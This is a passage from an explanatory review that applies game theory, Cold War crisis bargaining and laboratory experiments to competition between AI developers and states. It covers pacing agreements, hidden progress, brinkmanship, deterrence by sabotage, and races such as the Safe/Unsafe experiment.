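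The calculation is simplest if the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profit grows when it advances at full speed, and *β* the rate at which its profit shrinks when its rival does. If both race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*, which is 0.10 a year in this example. Let safety advance at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5) and let the discount rate *r* be 0.15. In years of current profit, the two courses are worth:

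Joint pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10

Joint racing: 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) = 1/(0.05 + *λ*)

Pacing is better for both firms once *λ* exceeds 0.05 a year, but a firm can't bring about joint pacing by slowing down alone. The next table shows the value to one firm if neither firm reacts to the other, with *α* at 0.30, *β* at 0.20 and a hazard rate of 0.10.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
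|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 10 | 3.3 |
| **Firm races** | 20 | 6.7 |

If the two firms couldn't react to each other, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Because they can react, pacing can be stable. Suppose each firm paces until it sees the other speed up, and then races permanently. A firm that speeds up first gets 6.7, which is less than the 10 it gets if both keep pacing, and not the 20 it would get if its rival kept pacing. Racing can also be stable, because a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens gets 3.3 by pacing and 6.7 by racing. Pacing alone wouldn't reduce the danger either, since the hazard depends on the more advanced firm.

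A leading firm can reduce the danger by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. But if it alone slows from full speed to half speed, it gives up 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 a year in profit growth. If both firms slow, each gives up only 0.05, because neither loses business to a rival at full speed. Slowing alone is therefore worth it only if the hazard rate is above 0.15.

The model therefore has three hazard regions, with boundaries at (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, which here equal 0.05 and 0.15. Below 0.05, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. Between 0.05 and 0.15, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Above 0.15, pacing is an equilibrium but always racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does. For a hazard that grows with distance from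 the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an equivalent constant rate and compare it with the same boundaries.

Faster safety research lowers both boundaries. If safety advanced at 0.8 of full speed, they would be 0.02 and 0.06, so a hazard rate of 0.10 would put the firms in the highest region. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier as well as making the technology safer. Restraint is harder when firms start late. With safety at half speed and a hazard rate of 0.10, two firms level with each other prefer to pause only if they are less than about 1.6 years of full-speed work ahead of the threshold. If the gap is larger, closing it would take more than three years, and they would do better to race.

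The model leaves out things that matter to a real company. It assumes that research costs nothing, that safety advances at the same speed whatever firms spend on it, and that a disaster costs firms only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to others.

### Progress behind closed doors

A developer that has promised to pace itself can break the promise in secret. In the last part of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden and bring neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys them after a fixed lag *L*. During that lag, the firm can develop at full speed while its rival keeps to the slower pace. When the rival finds out, it can race too, but it starts *L*(1 − *g*) behind.

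A firm deciding whether to cheat weighs that lead against the race that will follow. With the numbers above and a hazard rate of 0.10, the formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* implies that pacing survives any lag up to 5.8 years. The limit falls to one year at a hazard rate of 0.06 and to six months at 0.055. A lag of a few months would therefore break an agreement only if pacing was barely better than racing to begin with. Pacing can survive any lag in the highest hazard region and fails even without a lag in the lowest.

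How much AI-assisted research enlarges this lead depends on whether it also speeds up safety research. The table below returns to the earlier example of a three-month lag and a rival that keeps to half speed, the pace of safety research. It adds the case in which safety research doesn't speed up, and gives the hidden lead in months of work at the original full speed.

| | Lead after three months | Lag that would keep the lead at 1.5 months | Hazard rate above which joint pacing beats racing |
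|---|---|---|---|
| Original speeds | 1.5 months | 3 months | 0.05 |
| Capability and safety research both twice as fast | 3 months | 6 weeks | 0.10 |
| Only capability research twice as fast | 4.5 months | 1 month | 0.15 |

If AI doubles the speed of capability research and nothing else, the hidden lead triples, because the cheating firm moves at four times its rival's pace instead of twice. Pacing also becomes less attractive to an honest firm, which gives up more growth by holding back. Faster research could also make pacing more attractive by taking firms further above the safety threshold and so raising the hazard, but the constant-hazard case ignores this effect. A doubling is a realistic case, since it is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic.

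Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research. The evaluator would need to report often to keep up with faster research, since an annual inspection would miss most of what matters in the table.

### When a developer falls behind

A developer that falls behind may try harder or give up. Economists have used models of patent races, in which only the first to finish gets the prize, to explain why it might give up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that under some conditions a tiny head start is enough to drive rivals out. Christopher Harris and John Vickers also studied how falling behind discourages competitors in the years that followed.

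Suppose a patent is worth 100 and each of two firms would have to spend another 20 to finish. If the firm in front can always stay in front, the other has no chance of winning, so it leaves at once and the leader can work at whatever pace suits it. But if a lucky discovery gives the second firm a 30 per cent chance of overtaking, its expected winnings are 30, more than the 20 it would spend, so it stays. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues also found that the result depends on whether a firm that is behind can overtake the leader.

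Frontier developers have more reason to stay in the race than a firm competing for a patent. Their leads are usually short, and a company with the second-best model still has customers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reflects this, since the follower in its pacing equilibrium races at full speed until it catches up. But the model leaves out the cost of research, which makes it easy for the follower to keep going. A developer that must borrow billions of dollars for its next training run is more like the firm with 20 to spend, and a rival's clear lead could persuade it or its lenders to stop.

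Hostility also affects how the state that is behind behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivalry is moderate, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up. In a related model by the same team, a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. People who are behind don't always give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, trailing players took more risk.

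### Knowing how strong a rival is

A rival's lead can discourage a developer only if the developer knows about it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, asked whether a race is safer when the competitors know one another's strength. They added luck to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, so the fastest competitor doesn't always win. A parameter called *decisiveness* sets how much a small lead matters. If one state's performance is 0.1 better than its rival's, it wins 52 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 88 per cent when it is 20.

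They compared three situations:

- **Unknown:** neither state knows even its own capability. This is never more dangerous than private knowledge, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to gamble.
- **Private:** each state knows only its own capability. Weak states cut corners to make up for their weakness, and sometimes they win.
- **Public:** both capabilities are known. States that are far apart compete less, while states that are close cut corners on safety to get in front.

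In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a great deal, and a state that learns it is level with its rival gains little by skimping on safety. It gains a lot when decisiveness is high enough for the slightest lead to settle the race.

It is hard to say whether frontier AI is above or below that point. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology builds incrementally on an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for something that works. Training a larger model by a known method looks like the first case, and progress that depends on a new idea looks like the second. It may therefore be safer for an outside evaluator to confirm that a developer is keeping to an agreed pace than to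 publish exactly how far ahead the developer is.

In the basic model, only the winner's safety matters. If the loser can also cause a disaster, each state benefits less from its own care, so it takes less care. In the unknown case, with the numbers from the same example and a race decided by the slightest lead, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent when only the winner's safety counts and 56 per cent when both states' safety counts equally. AI is probably closer to the situation where both count, since a developer that finishes second would also have a powerful system.

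Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the nuclear and space races. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its intercontinental missiles without showing them. The United States believed it was far behind and built as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. With Sputnik, by contrast, the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its technology when it was only slightly ahead, and this also led to a race. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and concede that decisiveness is difficult to measure. The model also assumes that states estimate each other's strength correctly on average, whereas in the missile race the United States was responding to a Soviet lead that didn't exist.

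## What crises between states show, and where companies differ

Governments have a much longer record of dangerous standoffs than AI developers do. Cold War strategists asked how a state could get its way by threatening a war that would ruin it too. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a reprint of a 1959 lecture, treats the problem as a game in which the victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept resistance or punish it. Punishing usually harms the threatener so much that the victim has good reason to doubt the threat.

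### Threats that leave something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) proposed that a state could threaten a risk of disaster instead of a certain one. Nobody believes a passenger who threatens to capsize a rowing boat and drown everyone in it. A passenger who starts rocking the boat is more persuasive, because the boat might tip over whether or not anyone wants it to. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". In a nuclear crisis, the chance could come from a false alarm, an officer's panic or a misread manoeuvre. Deliberately raising a shared risk to make the other side back down is called *brinkmanship*.

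The tactic works only if the danger can increase gradually. In one of Schelling's examples, a driver frightens an armed hitchhiker by speeding up. If the car were perfectly safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to crash at 60, the driver could not make a believable threat.

It is also easier to keep someone from starting something than to make them stop. A driver who parks across a road leaves the decision to collide to the oncoming driver. To make the parked driver move, the oncoming driver has to create a danger and keep it going until the parked driver gives way. A developer that wants a rival to abandon a project already under way has the harder task.

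### How much risk is worth running

Suppose a developer values winning a standoff at 100, conceding at 40 and disaster at −500, and expects its rival to give way unless disaster comes first. If *p* is the chance of disaster, holding out is worth 100 − 600*p* on average. That is more than 40 only if *p* is below 10 per cent. In general, a developer should hold out only while:

*p* < (win − concede)/(win − disaster)

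The right-hand side is the *critical risk*, here 60/600. Schelling derived the same limit as 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is the payoff gap between conceding and disaster divided by the gap between winning and conceding. In this example *X* is 540/60, or 9.

The critical risk halves to 5 per cent if the value of conceding rises from 40 to 70, or if disaster becomes about twice as bad, at −1,100. A developer that could concede and still do well therefore has as much reason to give way as one that fears disaster much more. The critical risk also falls to about 5 per cent if there is only an even chance that the rival will give way and the developer would eventually concede if the rival did not.

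A small risk adds up if a standoff lasts. At 1 per cent a week, the chance of disaster reaches about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year. But a developer that has survived ten weeks can apply the rule again to the next ten and get the same answer, so it may keep going far longer than it would have agreed to at the start. Its survival does not show that the danger was exaggerated, and Schelling compares it to surviving one round of Russian roulette.

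The side making the threat should create a risk only just above its rival's limit, because the threat may fail. The rival may misunderstand it, may already have committed itself, or may not fear the disaster. If both sides have the payoffs above, a threat of certain disaster is worth making only if its chance of failure is below 10 per cent. A threat that carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster is worth making if its chance of failure is below about 53 per cent. This assumes that both threats are equally likely to fail, which Schelling calls a somewhat special assumption, since some rivals would ignore a small risk but not a large one.

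*Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) models a nuclear crisis in which neither side knows the other's resolve. In the model, the side that can tolerate more risk may still concede if it overestimates its opponent's resolve. McDermott argues that a leader's risk tolerance, emotional self-control and resilience affect how much leverage they get from a shared danger. Two chief executives facing the same payoffs might therefore give way at different times.

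Applying the theory to real events is difficult. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) put numbers into a model of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis and concluded that it came very close to the brink, but their result depends on payoffs that nobody can observe directly. A policy roundtable published by RJISSF, an international security forum, raises a more basic objection. Brinkmanship depends on a real possibility that states will stumble into a war neither intends, and that idea rests largely on one episode, the crisis of July 1914. If leaders keep better control than the theory supposes, deliberately raising the risk of war is less frightening. The equivalent danger in AI doesn't depend on leaders losing control of a crisis, because a system could fail while everyone at the company was in full control of their decisions.

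### Why bargains fail

If a fight is costly to both sides, there should be a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states contest territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them 20. Each can expect 30 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each side between 30 and 70. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational states sometimes fail to find such a division.

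One is *private information*. States know things about their own strength and resolve that their opponents don't, and they have an incentive to exaggerate. If one state in the example thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the other thinks it has 70 per cent, they will demand at least 60 and 50. These add up to 110, so no division satisfies both. They can't settle the disagreement by talking, because a weak state would also claim to be strong.

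The other is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would accept a bargain if they could trust each other to keep it. A state that is growing stronger can promise to settle for half the territory, but it will later be able to take more, so its opponent may prefer to fight now. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to states approaching advanced AI and treats commitment as the more serious one. Recursive self-improvement would make the commitment problem worse, since a small lead could soon become a large one.

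Fearon also considers *indivisible stakes*, such as a holy site that neither side can usefully share, but finds them less convincing because states usually have other issues to trade, or could draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. A lottery would be better for both sides than a war, but only if the loser could be trusted to accept the result. Even if only one AI developer can be first, the profits from being first can be divided. It is harder to get the winner to pay the others their share after it has won.

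The size of the demand matters too. Sechser points out in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that a state that demands more also runs a greater risk of war. By the same reasoning, a rival developer is more likely to accept a six-week delay than a permanent stop.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished two ways for a state to show that it is serious. It can *sink costs* by paying for something up front, such as moving troops, or *tie its hands* by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. In the critical-risk example, if a developer spends 30 on a data centre that it can't sell, its payoffs fall to 70, 10 and −530, but its critical risk is still 10 per cent. The spending doesn't increase the developer's resolve, but it can reveal it, since a developer that expected to concede might not think the spending worthwhile. If the developer instead promises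 investors a release date, so that conceding is worth only 20, its critical risk rises to 13 per cent.

Tying hands therefore makes a threat more believable and harder to back down from. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. A developer's public promise to slow down can likewise be more believable and harder to abandon if breaking it would be embarrassing.

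### The record of threats and arms races

The International Crisis Behavior project, which Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld founded, covers around 500 crises since 1918. It classifies the result for each participant as victory, compromise, stalemate or defeat. Matthew Kroenig used its data for *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), a study of 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents. He found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to achieve its aims.

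In the same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a less favourable conclusion about nuclear threats in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*. They examined 210 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour. Threats by nuclear states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for other states. They also found no advantage for nuclear states in a fuller analysis.

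The two studies differ partly because they count different things. A state can do well in a crisis without making a threat, and a threat can fail in a crisis that its maker later wins by force. Alexander Downes and Sechser had already argued in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that the datasets researchers most often used to study threats contained few threats, and classified outcomes in a way that didn't properly measure whether a threat had worked. The figure of 20 to 32 per cent is therefore a better guide to explicit demands than to crises in general.

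Research on arms races has produced a similar disagreement. Michael Wallace, in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), studied 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had split the world wars into many separate cases and counted each as further evidence. Paul Diehl (1983) used different measures and found that only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up by both sides led to war, and that most of the wars had no such build-up before them. Susan Sample (1997) still found that build-ups made escalation more likely. The link probably exists, but it is much weaker than Wallace found.

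*Selection bias* affects all these figures, because disputes don't enter the data at random. In an invented example, 100 states each face a stronger rival. Eighty give way before anyone makes a threat. The other 20 are unusually determined, and only 6 of them comply when threatened. A researcher who counts threats finds a success rate of 30 per cent, although the stronger side got its way in 86 of the 100 cases. Selection can instead exaggerate the effect of arms races, because states that already expect to fight are likely to arm first. War may then follow an arms race without the race having caused it.

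Public standoffs between AI developers are a biased sample for the same reason. A company that drops a project because a rival is ahead has no reason to announce it. Anyone who counts only the visible confrontations will conclude that developers rarely give way.

### Where companies differ

The most important difference is that most of the danger in a nuclear crisis would pass if one state backed down, but a developer that stops is still exposed to the shared hazard if its rival continues. Tan makes a related argument, that the AI race has no second strike.

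This changes the critical-risk rule. Suppose the rival would cause a disaster with probability *q* if it continued alone. Conceding is worth 40 − 540*q* instead of 40, and the developer should hold out while the total chance of disaster is below 0.1 + 0.9*q*. If *q* is 20 per cent, the limit is 28 per cent, so the developer's own participation may add at most 8 percentage points to the risk. If *q* is 50 per cent, the limit is 55 per cent.

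Companies also have no lawful way to use force, so a rival can take a developer's customers and staff but can't invade it. Losing a race may therefore harm a company less than losing a war harms a state, which should make conceding easier. However, Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, warns that a private developer might use cyber espionage against foreign rivals linked to a state, and that this could start a conflict between governments.

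A company can leave the contest by selling itself, merging with a rival or using its computing power for a different business, and its shareholders may profit. States seldom have such exits. Companies can also pay each other to settle, for example by exchanging shares, so that the developer that gives way still profits from the other's success. In the critical-risk example, a settlement that raised the value of conceding to 70 would halve the risk worth running.

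Competition law restricts some of these solutions. Governments can sign a treaty that limits their missiles, but companies that agree to delay products or restrict output may be breaking the law, even if they do it for safety. Regulators can also block a merger between leading rivals. This may be one reason for developers to announce restraint separately and hope that others follow.

On the other hand, companies are subject to governments. States have no central authority above them, so each must look after its own security (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*). Companies can sign contracts that courts enforce, and a government can impose the same rule on all the developers in its territory. Both would help with Fearon's commitment problem. But governments can also discourage restraint. Rehman notes that in a war with China, the United States could invoke the Defense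 Production Act of 1950 to make AI companies support its military needs. Investors can also put pressure on companies by refusing to finance either a long pause or another expensive training run.

Whether developers are harder to monitor than states depends on what a rival needs to know. A large data centre is difficult to hide, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' projects. It is harder to judge what the computers are producing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. They suggest that two states could both think they were likely to win. Rehman contrasts this with 1949, when American and British aircraft collected radioactive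 samples on paper filters after the first Soviet nuclear test, though some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the evidence.

AI also has so many civilian uses that inspectors would have trouble identifying the military ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the expert collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argue that monitoring AI would expose too many economic and military secrets for ordinary arms control to work. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military systems recognisable. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of markets. With governments as members, the companies would presumably have less to fear from competition law. The cartel would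 make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI, but it would not slow either of them.

Lastly, the standard theory of crises concerns two sides, but there are more than two frontier developers. If each rival has an even chance of giving way and decides independently, the chance that a developer's rivals all give way is one in two when it has one rival and one in eight when it has three. A company that concedes to one rival also can't be sure which competitor will benefit.

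Lessons from state crises therefore apply best to questions about what rivals believe about each other, such as how a developer shows that it is serious or why two rivals misjudge each other. The success rates of military threats are less relevant, because companies rarely make comparable threats and have many more ways to settle.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists apply crisis theory to AI more directly, by treating the race as one between states. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would let a rival build *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, on its own. A rival that lost control of the system would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and that threat should deter a state from trying. They call this *Mutual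 Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference in training runs. If that failed, a state could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also propose building data centres far from cities, leaving them unfortified and allowing inspections. They expect a voluntary halt to fail, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it.

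Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
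- If it does, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The figure is rough because Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, while also noting that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate.

Critics mainly object that a rival has no clear line to defend. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a country can enlarge its training runs a little at a time without giving its opponent an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that an unclear line can still deter, and that a small first attack would show where the line was. A saboteur would also have to weigh the danger of retaliation, particularly after a strike on American soil. Hidden attacks are the least likely to provoke a war, but as Karl Mueller points out in Kreps and colleagues' collection, a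 state can't easily threaten to punish an attack if it doesn't know who carried it out.

Fearon, writing in the same collection, questions the fear behind the whole argument. He doubts that even very advanced AI could reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons or block them all, because the opponent could use decoys and the attacker could never test its plan in real conditions. If he is right, a nuclear power that lost the AI race would still be too dangerous to invade, so it would have less reason to risk a war over the race. Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of losing their deterrent could still provoke an attack.

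Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker but acknowledges that private companies there make many of the key decisions about AI. In this theory, developers are mostly targets. Rehman notes that their staff and equipment are outside secure government sites, and that the United States hasn't said which companies it would defend.

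## Experiments with people in races and standoffs

Experiments can show how one side would act if the other moved differently, which the record of past crises can't. Economists have run experiments on patent races, crowded markets and rushed investments. In one recent experiment, people played companies racing to develop a technology.

### A race between Safe and Unsafe development

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran that experiment and report it in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and put them in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at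 the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points each round, and Unsafe always paid more than Safe.

A player who had chosen Unsafe in any round and then won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

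Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting any data, and the results supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, although the first hypothesis was that they would choose Safe more often at 90 per cent. For a winner who played like the average player, the risk of a setback was about a third in the 60 per cent group and a half in the 90 per cent group. Players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe, as the second hypothesis had proposed it would.

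The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing some of these results. Its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, and the difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the groups took part on different dates and differed in make-up. South Africans were 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

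### What one Unsafe move is worth

The payoffs may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The table shows one player's expected points in a nine-round race, the average length under the rules. The first three rows match Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas, and the last follows from the same rules.

| The player's moves and the rival's | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
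| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe once against always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

Two players who always choose Safe each earn 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, for a total of 110.4 points. One Unsafe move in nine carries a ninth of the maximum risk, or 10 per cent in the most dangerous group, so the player can still expect 99.4 points. The rival gets 8.6. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent lowers the expected score of a player who chooses Unsafe once by less than 4 points. This can't be the whole explanation, because most players chose Unsafe far more than once.

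In the 90 per cent group, coming second can be better than winning. Suppose a player chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe in the other eight, against a rival who always chooses Unsafe. The player stays half a step behind and collects 16.6 points without risk, while the winner can expect only 11.8. A real developer in second place would not be protected in this way if the leader's system caused a disaster.

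### How players responded to each other

After the planned tests failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. These analyses are *exploratory*, meaning the researchers chose them after seeing the data. With enough comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so exploratory results are best treated as ideas to test on new players.

Players tended to copy their rival's last move, and this was the clearest pattern. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. But in a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more inclined to choose Unsafe from the start, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some apparent retaliation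 may therefore come from pairs in which both players were already inclined to choose Unsafe.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead, so players who were behind took more risk. This result is barely significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates instead link a bigger lead to slightly more Unsafe play.

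Players who opened with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later, with odds about 1.2 to 1.3 times as high, possibly just because they were more aggressive people. Together, all the factors in the fullest analysis, including nationality and attitude to risk, improve its fit to the decisions by only about 4 per cent, so most of the variation between choices remains unexplained.

None of these patterns establishes a cause. The experimenters set the maximum risk, but the players determined who was ahead and what the rival had just done. Pairing people with a computer that made Safe and Unsafe moves at random would be a better test of retaliation. The experiment also had no group that developed the technology without a rival, so it can't show whether competition makes people less careful.

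### Do people give up when they fall behind?

Some patent-race models predict that a competitor who falls behind will give up. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested one of them, Harris and Vickers's 1987 multi-stage model, in an experiment. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were a long way behind. Contrary to the model's prediction, the race did not become something like a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied competitors did invest more near the finish, but this only weakly supports the theory, because people generally invested more as they progressed.

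A developer that falls behind could respond by investing more or by taking more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward. Together with Zizzo's results, this makes it doubtful that a small lead would cause a frontier developer's rivals to drop out. But Zizzo's players didn't have to persuade a lender to keep financing them.

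### Who leaves a market first?

Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, tested who quits when a market has room for only one firm. They ran 16 sessions with 190 people at two American universities. Each person played 20 rounds, usually against a new opponent. While both players stayed in the market, each took in 100 points a second. If one left, the other took in 400. Staying also had a cost per second, which the computer drew at random and showed only to the player paying it. Nobody could return after leaving, and the round had a 1 per cent chance of ending each second.

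A player with a cost of 250 loses 150 points a second while sharing the market, but would gain 150 a second alone. Oprea and colleagues tested a 1986 model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, which implies that this player should leave after about 30 seconds if costs range from 95 to 405, but after about 23 seconds if they range from 40 to 460. In the wider range, about one rival in seven has a cost below 100 and can share the market forever at a profit, so the player has less reason to wait for the rival to leave.

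The results were close to the theory's predictions. In the later rounds, the higher-cost player left first in 76 per cent of cases and the lower-cost player in 18 per cent. The other 6 per cent of rounds ended before anyone left. When the costs were far apart, the higher-cost player left first nearly every time. The median difference between actual and predicted exit times was zero. Contests were shorter with the wider range of costs. It made no significant difference whether players lost money by staying or gave up money they could have earned elsewhere.

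This suggests that the developer with the highest costs could be the one to withdraw from a standoff, even if nobody knows what the others are spending. Most players don't seem to have stayed too long out of pride, although some stayed longer than the theory predicts.

People may do worse when everyone needs somebody to give way. Oprea and colleagues cite an experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman in which three players, who knew one another's payoffs, waited for someone to volunteer. The player predicted by theory to volunteer did so only 41 per cent of the time. Developers who all want someone to slow down first are in a similar position.

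### Competition and the rush to invest

*Preemption Games* (2008), by Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, tested people under pressure to act early. Its 72 participants played an investment game, first alone and then in 600 groups of three. The investment's value moved up and down at random, tended to rise, and could vanish at any moment. Each player also had a private cost between 50 and 80. The first to invest received the current value minus their own cost, and the others got nothing.

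Suppose investing costs a player 60. According to the theory, a player with no rivals should wait until the investment is worth 90 in one version of the game and 108 in the other, where waiting is more valuable. With two rivals, the same player should invest by the time it is worth about 67 in either version. Competition therefore cuts the profit from 30 or 48 to at most about 7.

People did invest at lower values in groups than alone, and the player with the lowest cost usually moved first. Making waiting more valuable had a large effect on people playing alone but no significant effect on groups. If AI developers behave similarly, learning that another month of testing would be especially useful might lead a developer with no close rival to delay a release, but have little effect in a race. The comparison is limited because a player who invested too early in this game lost only potential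 profit and put nobody in danger.

### Do faster responses help people cooperate?

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested this with prisoner's dilemmas that lasted 60 seconds. Each player earned 10 points per minute while both cooperated, and 4 or 8 while both defected. When only one defected, that player earned 14 or 18 points per minute and the other earned nothing.

In some sessions, players could switch at any time and saw each other's switches immediately. In others, the minute was split into eight equal parts, and players learned each other's choices only at the end of each part. In the rest, only one choice per player counted, and neither player saw the other's until the minute was over. The table gives the median share of time that both players cooperated, after 12 rounds to learn the game.

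| Payoff for defecting alone / for both defecting | Switch at any time | Eight parts | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 / 4 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 / 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 / 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |

Players gained little by defecting when the other player could respond quickly. When players could switch at any time, they typically answered a defection within 0.62 seconds, or about 1 per cent of the minute. A player who defected for a payoff of 18 therefore gained only about 0.08 points before the other responded. When the minute was divided into eight parts, the gain was 1 point, a tenth of what a player earned by cooperating throughout. In further sessions, Friedman and Oprea divided the minute into between 2 and 60 parts. Cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the parts got shorter, and with one-second parts it was close to the level in continuous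 play.

They also derived a formula for the share of the game that players should spend cooperating:

1 − √2 × *xτ*/(10 − *y*)

Here *x* is the payoff for defecting alone, *y* is the payoff when both defect, and *τ* is the time it takes to respond, as a fraction of the whole game. The formula assumes players will settle for slightly less than the best possible payoff. It predicts no cooperation once *τ* exceeds about 8 per cent with the payoffs in the table that least favour cooperation, or about 30 per cent with those that most favour it.

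If the same formula applied to two developers who expected their race to last two years, those limits would be about two months and seven months. If AI-assisted research cut the race to one year, both limits would halve.

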